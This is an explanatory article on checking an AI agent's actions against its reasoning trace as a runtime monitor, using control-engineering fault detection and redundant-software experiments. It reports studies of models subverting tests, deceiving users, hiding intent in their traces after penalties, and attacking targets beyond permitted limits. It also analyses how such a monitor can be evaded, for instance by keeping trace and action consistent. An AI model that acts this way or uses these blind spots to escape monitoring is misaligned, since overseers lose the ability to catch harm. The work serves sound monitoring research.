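# Checking an AI Model's Actions Against Its Stated Reasoning as a Runtime Monitor

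## What the check compares and what a mismatch can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. These models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps first, and developers now train many of them to reason at length before they answer or act. The written steps are called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment service, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Because an agent's actions can delete files or move money, developers often run a monitor, a second program that watches the agent and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something looks wrong. One proposed monitor compares each action with the reasoning that the model wrote just before it. Engineers have long compared duplicate sensors and duplicate programs in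 a similar way, because a disagreement between two sources that should agree points to a fault.

### How the comparison works

An agent works in a loop. The model writes reasoning, issues an action and receives a result, which is added to the text it uses to write its next piece of reasoning. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) treats a run as a list of triples, (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, for thought, action and result. It also describes how a single triple can go wrong. An agent repairing a bug writes that it will run the tests relevant to the bug, but runs unrelated ones. Those tests really do pass, and the model's next piece of reasoning treats the result as proof that the repair worked. Someone reading only the results would miss this error, which is obvious when the thought is compared with the action.

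A consistency check automatically compares the action with the reasoning trace at every step, ideally before the action runs, and raises an alarm if the action doesn't carry out what the trace states. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built such a check for a self-driving model. Their monitor has to flag any planned path that contradicts, omits or materially departs from the manoeuvre in the trace, which is a good general definition of a mismatch. For agents that call software tools, *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) lists more specific mismatches: the agent calls a different tool from the one it named, calls the right tool with different parameters, never makes the call it announced, or makes a call it never announced.

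The exceptions in the same list show how much judgement the comparison needs. A model that says it will make a query, reasons a little longer and then makes the query has omitted nothing. A call that seems unexplained may carry out a plan from several turns back. Designers therefore usually give the comparison to a judge, a second language model that reads the trace and the action and scores whether they agree.

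### Three other checks that resemble it

Most work on monitoring reasoning traces reads them for signs of bad intent rather than comparing them with the model's actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) described using one language model to read another's traces and catch it subverting tests in coding tasks or deceiving users. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the traces no longer showed the intent behind it.

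Four months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, explained why reading traces might work. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers and can return to an earlier layer only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. Models also tend to write out steps even when they don't need to, and misbehaving models had often stated their intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". But the paper called the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only results might let the text drift away from readable English, training that grades the trace might make it less faithful to the model's actual reasoning, and new designs might reason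 without text.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, reading the trace was substantially more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra's traces contain less incriminating material, the model has more control over what goes into them, and it can complete many more tasks with no trace at all. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company still extended its misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work in Astra's public release.

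Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found related concerns at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind, which considers its newest model harder to monitor than past ones although its traces remain legible. They argue that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on several conditions: the trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the computation behind the answer, a monitor must catch the harm in it, and it must add something to what the actions already show. A consistency check also needs a trace that exists and makes sense, because otherwise there is nothing to compare with the action.

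A monitor that looks for intent flags "Let's hack" whatever the model does next, but a consistency check finds no mismatch if the model then hacks. OpenAI's monitor for Astra receives inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs together, so it could detect a mismatch, but its task is to detect misbehaviour of any kind.

Other monitors compare the action with the user's request and may ignore the reasoning. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent calls the "send money" tool instead. A request monitor should catch that error even if the reasoning trace announced the payment, in which case a consistency check would miss it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the request test as a function of the action, the history so far and the user's objective.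 The function returns 0 when the action does not serve the objective, such as when an assistant asked for recipes queries medical records. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a guardrail intercepts each action before it runs, passes the clearly acceptable ones after a quick check, and analyses the rest.

Checks on actions are already in wide use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, its coding agent now routes each tool call through a classifier by default on several subscription plans. Anthropic describes a classifier that stands in for a human approver and receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out Claude's own messages, which a consistency check would need.

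Agreement between reasoning and action also differs from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the process that produced the action. A model's internal computation may settle on an action before the trace begins. If the trace then gives a plausible justification and the action matches it, the trace is consistent with the action but unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the model's internal activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Testing this requires experiments on the model or its inputs, whereas anyone can judge consistency from a transcript, as *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) points out.

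*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that an unfaithful trace, one that doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, may still contain good evidence for a monitor. Conversely, a trace can reflect how the model reached its answer but be hard for a monitor to use. Li and colleagues altered an internal signal linked to one stated step in a model's analyses of computer code, and the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is some evidence that the stated step mattered. Yet a jury of three language models, given the correct answers, graded the same analyses with 42% accuracy, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

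### Four combinations of reasoning and action

What an alarm means depends on whether the stated reasoning was acceptable and whether the action was. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts agents' outputs in a similar way, by whether the agent's judgement of what to do was right and whether its action was. For the agent that repairs a bug, the combinations look like this:

| Stated reasoning | Action | Example | Consistency check |
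|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Plans to run the relevant tests and runs them | Silent, unless there is a harmless slip |
| Acceptable | Harmful | Plans to run the relevant tests and deletes them | Alarm |
| Harmful | Acceptable | Plans to delete failing tests and runs them instead | Alarm, although no harm follows |
| Harmful | Harmful | Plans to delete failing tests and deletes them | Silent |

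The comparison does not measure harm, so a harmful plan passes the check if the agent carries it out as stated. In the driving data of Yu and colleagues, one trace contained a plan to move left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. The check would have raised no alarm if the vehicle had followed that plan.

Harmless mistakes can trigger the check. Bouzenia and Pradel describe a repair agent that had already found a plausible patch, tried to refine it, and submitted an empty patch. The correct patch was available at the sixth round of the loop, but the agent continued to the thirty-eighth. This wasted computing time, which an operator might well want to know about, but it isn't a sign of bad intent.

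The check exists to catch harmful actions that follow acceptable plans, but even these mismatches take care to identify. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for traces that contain explicit language about risk and then lead to a forbidden tool call. In such a trace, the model may have mentioned the risk and decided to go ahead anyway, in which case its reasoning and action agree. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this ambiguity in simulated hacking exercises whose results appear in OpenAI's system card. In one subset of runs, Astra considered what the exercise permitted in every trace, yet still often attacked targets outside those limits. Whether each attack was a mismatch depends on what the model concluded in that trace.

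### Recall, precision and base rate

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasoning trace and planned path from a driving model made by NVIDIA. They judged 100 of the traces reliable, meaning accurate about the scene, safe in what they proposed and coherent. People then labelled each path for agreement with its trace and for safety. The published figures for those 100 pairs give these counts:

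| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Agreement | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at every mismatch and at nothing else. The base rate of unsafe paths, before any monitoring, is 9 in 100. The monitor flags 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, so its recall is 78%. Of its 26 alarms, 7 are for unsafe paths, so its precision is 27%. Only 3% of the paths that agreed with their traces were unsafe, so a mismatch does indicate that a path is more likely to be unsafe.

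A better judge could not raise that recall, because the other two unsafe paths matched their traces. No consistency check can therefore have a recall higher than the share of misbehaviour that involves a mismatch. Nine cases give only a rough estimate of that share (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 94%), and the table leaves out the 50 unreliable traces, seven of which proposed something unsafe.

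Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and serious misbehaviour by working agents seems to be much rarer than unsafe paths in this collection. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of them as severe, or 0.063%. That figure counts flags, so the true rate may differ. If it were the base rate, a check with the same 78% recall that raised a false alarm on only 1% of harmless tasks would catch 49 of the 63 harmful tasks in every 100,000. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 5%. At the false-alarm rate in the driving table, 19 in 91, it would raise nearly 21,000.

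### When the check is useful

A consistency check is worth running only if an agent's actions usually match its stated reasoning when it behaves well and usually don't when it behaves badly. Otherwise, the check will raise so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find, or it will miss most of the bad behaviour.

There is encouraging evidence that a model's actions match its stated decisions when it is behaving well, at least when it states them in a machine-readable form. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their announced decisions with their moves. When the model put its decision on a labelled line, the mismatch rate was between 0.7% and 1.8%. When a crude program searched the free text instead, the rate appeared to be 22% to 26%. This was largely because the program picked up options that the model had mentioned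 in passing, so most of the alarms from a badly built check can be false.

Many of the errors Wang's agents made arose earlier, between the reasoning and the announced decision. In one hand, a model estimated a 42% chance of winning where it needed 16.7%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then announced a call. A check that compares only the announced decision with the move would miss this sort of error whenever the two match. Checking the whole trace might catch it, but requires more difficult judgements.

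There is less evidence that a model's actions disagree with its stated reasoning when it behaves badly. The driving results offer some support, as do those of Bouzenia and Pradel, who found mismatches in 3.5% of the thought–action pairs in one coding agent's failed runs and 1% in its successful runs. Even in the failed runs, though, nearly every action matched its thought. Both studies also concern mistakes rather than deliberate misbehaviour. The traces that Korbak and colleagues describe suggest that a consistency check can miss deliberate misbehaviour, since a model that writes "Let's hack" and then hacks has done what it wrote. Less incriminating traces, of the kind OpenAI reports for Astra, could make the check more or less useful. If harmful actions increasingly follow innocent-looking plans, there will be more mismatches to detect, but if the traces merely become shorter or vaguer,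 there will be less stated reasoning to compare with the actions.

The comparison to redundant sensors is still an analogy that needs testing. Two sensors on an aircraft measure the same quantity independently, or nearly so, but a reasoning trace and an action come from the same model, which can read the trace as it produces the action. How well the engineering principle applies here depends on how much misbehaviour produces a detectable mismatch, how often a shared cause makes both the reasoning and the action go wrong (a common-mode failure), and whether a model can evade detection by keeping the two consistent while it misbehaves.

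## Theory from control engineering: residuals, thresholds and faults that leave no trace

Control engineers have studied consistency checks on aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants for about half a century, and their theory shows which faults a check can and cannot reveal. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2004) defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from acceptable behaviour. A sensor offset is a simple example. Chow's doctoral thesis, *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), divides detection into two stages. The detector first combines measurements into a residual, a number that should stay near zero while everything works. It then tests whether the residual is large enough to justify an alarm. In a consistency check on an AI agent, the residual is a judge's score for how far an action departs from the reasoning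 trace.

### Residuals and parity relations

Suppose that several sensors measure the speed of one aircraft. The monitor doesn't know the true speed, so it can't tell directly whether a reading is right, but it can compare the readings with one another. Engineers write the readings as

y = Hx + e + f

where y is the list of readings, x is the unknown true value, e is random noise and f is the fault, which is zero for a working sensor. The matrix H gives the reading that each sensor would produce for a given x if it were perfect. The engineer then chooses a second matrix V for which VH = 0, and computes the residual r = Vy. Since VHx is zero whatever the value of x,

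r = V(e + f)

The true speed cancels out, leaving only noise and faults. Each row of V defines a parity relation, a combination of readings that equals zero when there is no noise or fault. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, traces the idea to work by Potter and Suman in 1977. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, extended it to readings from different moments. Work on the method continues in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), which gives an equivalent condition for a matrix that removes a system's unknown internal state from the comparison.

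When three sensors measure the same speed, H is a column of three ones, and the differences between pairs of readings serve as residuals. The table assumes a true speed of 100 and no noise.

| Readings of sensors 1, 2, 3 | y₁ − y₂ | y₂ − y₃ | y₁ − y₃ | What the residuals suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault |
| 100, 106, 100 | −6 | 6 | 0 | Sensor 2 is faulty |
| 106, 106, 100 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Sensor 3 is faulty (wrong) |
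| 106, 106, 106 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault (wrong) |

When sensor 2 alone reads 106, the two differences that include it are non-zero and the third is zero. Chow generalizes this into a voting rule, in which an engineer clears every component that appears in a relation that holds, then looks for the component common to all the relations that fail. The rule works if only one component has failed. If sensors 1 and 2 share an offset, an engineer who follows the vote will replace sensor 3, the only one that works. If all three share it, every difference is zero and the fault goes undetected.

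### Why two sources cannot locate a fault

With two sensors, the only residual is y₁ − y₂. A value of 6 could mean that the first sensor reads 6 too high or that the second reads 6 too low. *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* (Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues, 2014) states that crewed aircraft and spacecraft need two motion sensor units to detect a failure and three to locate it. Its design uses four because such vehicles often have to tolerate two failures. The system compares each unit with the other three, using ε₁ = (3y₁ − y₂ − y₃ − y₄)/√12 for the first unit and matching formulas for the rest. If unit 1 reads 6 too high, ε₁ is about 5.2 and the other three values are about −1.7, so the largest value identifies the faulty unit. After discarding that unit, the system can still locate a second failure among the remaining three, but it can only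 detect a third, not locate it.

Comparing a reasoning trace with an action can reveal a mismatch, but identifying which of the two is wrong requires a third source. Suppose an agent writes that it will restart the test server and then issues a command that restarts the live one. The user's request is the third source here. The command is wrong if the user wanted the test server restarted, and the trace is wrong if the user wanted the live server restarted.

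A monitor can block an action and refer it to a person without identifying whether the stated plan or the action was wrong. Automatic recovery requires identifying which was wrong, because if the error was in the plan, making the agent carry out that plan causes the harm.

Engineers sometimes work around this limit by checking one of the two sources separately. Isermann describes a valve that controls cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft. One sensor measures the angle of the motor shaft, and another measures the angle of the flap, which the motor turns through a 2,500-to-1 gear. The residual is the flap angle minus the shaft angle divided by 2,500. The motor's electronics can check the shaft sensor, so a disagreement points to the flap sensor, and the controller can switch to the shaft reading. Yu and colleagues did something similar with their driving model by first setting aside the unreliable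 traces, which makes any remaining mismatch much more likely to be a problem with the planned path.

### Comparisons across several steps

Two sensors needn't measure the same thing to check each other. Chow uses the relation between speed v and acceleration a. If T is the time between readings, the speed at one reading should equal the previous speed plus T times the previous acceleration, which gives the residual

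r(k) = v(k) − v(k−1) − T·a(k−1)

Suppose the speed sensor starts reading 6 too high at step 10 and stays that way. At step 10 the residual jumps to 6, because v(10) contains the error and v(9) doesn't. From step 11 on, both speeds contain the error, so it cancels and the residual returns to zero, although the sensor is still wrong. A detector that misses the jump cannot detect the fault later from this residual. In Nyberg's terms, the fault is only weakly detectable in the residual.

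A check that compares each action with the reasoning just before it has the same weakness. An agent might say it will change one configuration file, edit two, and then start its next piece of reasoning by noting that both files are up to date. Every later action can then match the reasoning before it. The repair agent that ran the wrong tests continued this way.

Chow's second method predicts the speed from a single starting value and the accelerometer alone. An error in the speed sensor stays in the residual for as long as it lasts, but the accelerometer's noise accumulates in the prediction, so the method suits short periods or needs regular restarts. A monitor could similarly compare each of an agent's actions with the plan the agent stated at the beginning. An unannounced second edit would remain visible, but so would every sensible change of plan, and these accumulate over a long task.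 A third method corrects the prediction slightly towards the measured speed at each step. This limits the accumulated noise, but the evidence of a speed-sensor fault slowly fades. A monitor could similarly keep its own summary of the agent's plan and update it only when the trace contains a reason for the change.

Timing is another problem. In one of Chow's examples, a failed sensor violates one parity relation immediately and another one step later. A detector that decides at once will identify the wrong component, so it has to wait a step to identify the right one. A check for missing actions should likewise wait before it raises an alarm, in case the agent is still reasoning. Waiting would be dangerous with an unannounced action, which may do damage as soon as it runs.

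### Choosing a threshold

Without noise, any non-zero residual would prove that something was wrong. Real sensors are noisy, so the engineer sets a threshold and ignores residuals below it. Suppose that each of two sensors has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, following the usual bell curve, and that their errors are independent. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A threshold at three standard deviations of the difference, in either direction, lies at 4.24. Healthy sensors exceed it in 0.27% of comparisons. If one sensor has a fault of size 6, the difference centres on 6 instead of zero and exceeds the threshold about 89% of the time. Other choices give the following results:

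| Threshold, in standard deviations of the difference | False alarms per comparison | Fault of size 6 detected | Fault of size 3 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 99% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 89% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 60% | 3% |

Changing the threshold cannot lower both the false-alarm rate and the missed-alarm rate at once. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a trade-off. The engineer can lower both rates only by improving the residual itself, with quieter sensors or a better model.

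At a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent comparisons is 24%. Zanetti and colleagues therefore count how many of the most recent comparisons exceeded the threshold, rather than rejecting a sensor after a single large residual. They put the sensor on probation when the count reaches a set limit and declare it failed when the count reaches a higher limit. With the two sensors above, healthy noise has a 2.7% chance of exceeding the threshold at least once in ten comparisons, but only about a 0.03% chance of exceeding it at least twice. A lasting fault of size 6 will almost certainly exceed it twice.

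A judge that scores traces and actions from 0 to 10 also needs a threshold, but the developer has no bell curve from which to calculate its false-alarm rate and has to measure it on runs known to be harmless. Engineers do something similar when their equations are imperfect. Sheikhi and colleagues describe methods that measure how large the residual gets on fault-free data from a real system or a detailed simulator. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Even if a judge raises no false alarm in 3,000 independent harmless steps, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

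### Adding up small departures

A threshold on single residuals is a poor way to find small, lasting faults. Isermann makes the same criticism of simple limit checks, which react only after a relatively large change. The cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in industrial quality control, instead keeps a running total. Let z be the residual divided by its standard deviation. At each step k the monitor computes

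S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − c)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance c makes the total drift downwards while residuals are only noise, and the zero stops it from building up credit during a long healthy period. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, catches faults in the other direction.

If c = 0.5, h = 4.77 and a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation, the total rises by 0.5 per step on average and crosses the limit after about ten steps. In the two-sensor example, this shift corresponds to a fault of size 1.41. A single-residual threshold at three standard deviations takes about 44 steps on average to catch the same fault. Both tests produce a false alarm about once in 370 steps, so the faster detection comes from combining evidence across steps, which the single-residual test does not do.

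An agent might depart from its stated plan a little at a time, reading one more folder than it said it would or requesting slightly wider permissions than it needs. No single step would justify an alarm, but a running total of the judge's scores could. A running total doesn't help against an agent that deletes a database in one command. Zanetti and colleagues have the same problem with sensors, so they run two tests side by side, one on heavily smoothed data to detect slow drifts and one on lightly smoothed data to detect sudden changes.

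The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one step to the next, but a judge can repeat the same error. If an agent habitually writes terse plans and the judge scores them as slight departures, the total will climb steadily through a harmless run. The developer can raise the allowance to compensate, but the test will then respond only to larger departures.

### Faults with a zero residual

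Like the equal offset in three sensors, any fault of the form f = Hc leaves no residual under any parity relation, because Vf = VHc = 0. The readings become H(x + c), which is what working sensors would produce if the true value were x + c. With an offset of 6 in every sensor, an aircraft flying at 100 gives the same readings as one with working sensors flying at 106.

Sheikhi and colleagues state the corresponding test for a large class of linear systems. The columns of a matrix F are the directions in which a fault can move the readings. The fault is detectable if appending F to H increases the rank, the number of independent directions in the matrix. For an offset in sensor 1 alone, F is the column (1, 0, 0). Appending it to H = (1, 1, 1) raises the rank from 1 to 2, so the fault is detectable. For an equal offset in all three sensors, F is the same as H, so the rank stays at 1 and the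 fault is undetectable. The test doesn't depend on V. Nyberg accordingly treats detectability as a property of the system, since no residual can reveal a fault that is undetectable because of the system's structure.

For an agent, x can stand for what the model has decided to do. The trace reports the decision and the action carries it out. A slip in either one is a fault that the comparison can detect. If the model states a harmful decision and carries it out, only x changes, and the comparison is designed to cancel x. The comparison also misses an honest mistake that comes before both the trace and the action. If the model has mistaken a folder of customer records for temporary files, it will write that it is deleting temporary files and then delete that folder. A judge that reads only the trace and the command may find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, even a more careful judge would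 need another source of information, such as a listing of the folder's contents. In the aircraft, a speed estimate from satellite positioning would similarly reveal the three sensors' shared offset, if the estimate didn't have the same offset.

Shared causes of error matter much more for a model than for well-separated sensors, because a model's trace and action come from the same weights and the same input. Zanetti and colleagues assume that their units' errors are independent and that only one unit fails at a time, which is plausible for separate units. The assumption is harder to defend for programs that separate teams write for the same task, because these can also share faults.

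Correlated errors make a comparison between two sensors look more reliable than it is. If each sensor has noise of standard deviation 1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the residual (the difference between their readings) has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). This falls from 1.41 with no correlation to 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9. False alarms at a fixed threshold almost disappear, but only because the sensors tend to be wrong together. Likewise, a low rate of mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions is weak evidence of safety unless there is reason to believe that its misbehaviour would produce mismatches.

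### Where the analogy breaks

The engineer knows H from the physics of the system and can prove that V removes x. Nobody has such a matrix for language, so a judge takes the place of V, and its scores may depend on the task as well as on the mismatch between reasoning and actions. It might find more apparent departures in long coding tasks than in short emails because there is more to misread. A developer can test for this by running the judge on harmless transcripts from many kinds of task and comparing the false-alarm rates. If the rates differ greatly, the residual depends on the task, and one threshold won't suit every task.

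The lack of physical equations doesn't by itself rule out fault detection. Sheikhi and colleagues review many fault detectors built from recorded data instead of a model. But the methods that first fit a model to the data assume that the system belongs to a known class, often linear systems, and their guarantees depend on this assumption. No comparable class covers everything an agent might write and do.

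Differences in meaning are also harder to measure than differences between numbers. The difference between 106 and 100 is 6, but there is no agreed distance between "clean up the project" and a command that removes an old branch of the code. The plan is so vague that it permits the command without mentioning it. A sensor that reported "somewhere between 50 and 150" would be a poor one because its reading would agree with almost anything. A vague trace similarly makes a consistency check easy to pass, so a developer should record how often traces are too vague to test instead of counting those cases as agreement.

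When a model is imperfect, Chow recommends building residuals mainly on the relations that engineers know well. For an aircraft, the relation between speed and acceleration is exact, since acceleration is the rate at which speed changes. Another relation depends on aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only from experiment and less accurately. An agent has some nearly exact relations too. Software can compare the tool that the trace names with the tool that the agent calls, or a stated payment with the amount sent, without interpreting much language. Wang's poker experiments showed the benefit, as there were far fewer apparent mismatches when the model put its decision on a labelled line. Whether an action serves the purpose of a plan is a less exact question, so the judge's answer deserves less weight. However, the exact comparisons cover less, because an agent can name the right tool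 and use it for the wrong purpose.

Sensor noise is random and independent of the monitor, whereas a model's errors depend systematically on its training and input, so they can recur in every similar case. A model may also evade detection by acting in ways that keep the residual at zero.

### The precision of a perfect consistency check

Precision, unlike the detection rates above, also depends on p, the base rate of misbehaviour among all actions. Let d be the recall ceiling, the share of misbehaviour that involves a mismatch, and let b be the share of good actions that involve one anyway. Out of N actions, pN are misbehaviour, and a perfect check, which flags every mismatch and nothing else, raises an alarm at pdN of these. The other (1 − p)N are good, and (1 − p)bN of these cause a false alarm. Dividing the real cases by all the alarms cancels N:

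precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)b)

The perfect check has recall d. Like detectability, d is a property of the system, not of the judge. For the driving data of Yu and colleagues, p = 9/100, d = 7/9 and b = 19/91 give a precision of 27%, which matches the value computed directly from their counts. The next table uses invented values, with d fixed at 50%, to show how strongly precision depends on p and b.

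| Base rate p | Precision if b = 1% | Precision if b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% |

When misbehaviour is rare, half of the alarms will be real only if b is about equal to p times d. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recall ceiling of 50%, this means good actions can depart from their traces at most about once in 2,000 times. For the pair of sensors, a threshold at three standard deviations would have a precision of only about 25% if a fault of size 6 were present in 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

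The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Before an alarm, the odds that an action is misbehaviour are p to 1 − p. An alarm multiplies them by d/b. If d and b are equal, the alarm carries no information. If d is smaller than b, an alarm lowers the odds of misbehaviour. This could happen with a model whose stated reasoning describes its hacks accurately but its routine work carelessly. A developer therefore has to measure both d and b.

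The absence of an alarm is also informative. With p = 1 in 1,000, d = 50% and b = 1%, an action that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being misbehaviour, half the risk before the check. That reduction may make the check worth having even when most alarms are false, provided that someone has the capacity to review them.

A real judge does worse than the perfect check. Suppose it flags a share s of true mismatches and a share m of actions that match their traces. Its recall becomes ds + (1 − d)m, and its false-alarm rate on good actions becomes bs + (1 − b)m. With s = 90%, m = 1% and the same values of p, d and b, recall falls from 50% to about 46% and precision from 4.8% to about 2.4%. Precision falls mainly because of the small error rate on matching pairs, since nearly all actions match. These errors also raise recall slightly, because some of them flag misbehaviour with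 no mismatch. A judge with a high m could exceed the recall ceiling, but only by flagging actions at random.

All of these rates must refer to the same unit. If 1% of good actions involve a mismatch, and mismatches occur independently, about 63% of good runs of 100 actions will contain at least one. d also rises for whole runs, because a run that includes misbehaviour has more chances for a mismatch. But some of those mismatches will fall on harmless steps, and the reviewer will learn nothing from them about the harmful one. An operator who reviews whole runs needs values of p, d and b for whole runs, and can't take them from tests on single actions.

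## Experiments on redundant software: why separate versions fail together

Control theory explains why a fault that the trace and the action share leaves a zero residual, but it can't predict how often such faults will occur. Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1980s, in experiments that measured how often programs failed together when different people had written them separately for the same task. The programs did so far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A reasoning trace and an action are much less separate than those programs, since one model writes both.

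### N-version programming

Running two copies of a program protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because both copies contain the mistake. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy, in which several teams write programs from the same specification without communicating. All the programs run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

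The case for redundant software rested on the assumption that versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000, independence implies that a given pair fails together on 1 input in a million, and that a majority fails on about 3 in a million. The idea came from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, accepts independence for parts that wear out physically but warns that it does not immediately follow for software. Programming mistakes don't come from wear, and programmers who find the same step confusing may all make the same mistake.

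Some systems compared two programs without voting, so they didn't have to work out which program was wrong. A consistency check works more like these systems than like ones that vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

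### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same part of a missile-defence system. The program reads a set of radar points, tests 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

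The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. Each version produced 241 results per input, and any difference from the results of a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. At least three versions failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Having programmers at two universities didn't prevent common faults either, since all those found in a preliminary analysis involved versions from both.

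More than one programmer made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. But versions with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers at limited precision. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs.

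Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same input. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. An unusual input could lead each program into code where its author had made a different mistake. Counting the mistakes two versions share is therefore not enough to estimate how often they will fail together.

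### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured casual classroom programming. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. They pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, which used six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance in that study, only one pair was identical.

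Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults can't show whether failures coincide, and that the Los Angeles study had published no failure rates. They also argued that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that the versions had little room to differ. The strongest evidence for their position is the NASA-led study, which had 20 versions and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, the group that analysed those versions, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

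Students wrote all of these programs, and the programs were small, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Redundancy still reduced failures. When Knight and Leveson formed three-version systems from their 27 programs, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0001%.

### Why separate teams are not enough

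Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that separate development doesn't produce independent failures. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. Now pick two programs separately and give both the same random input. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

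P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared mean would be the probability of two versions failing together if they failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if essentially every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs each defeat half of all versions and the rest defeat none. A version chosen at random then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two such versions would both fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. They actually both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times the prediction. Nearly all of that 0.25% comes from the variance in difficulty between inputs. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.5% to 50%.

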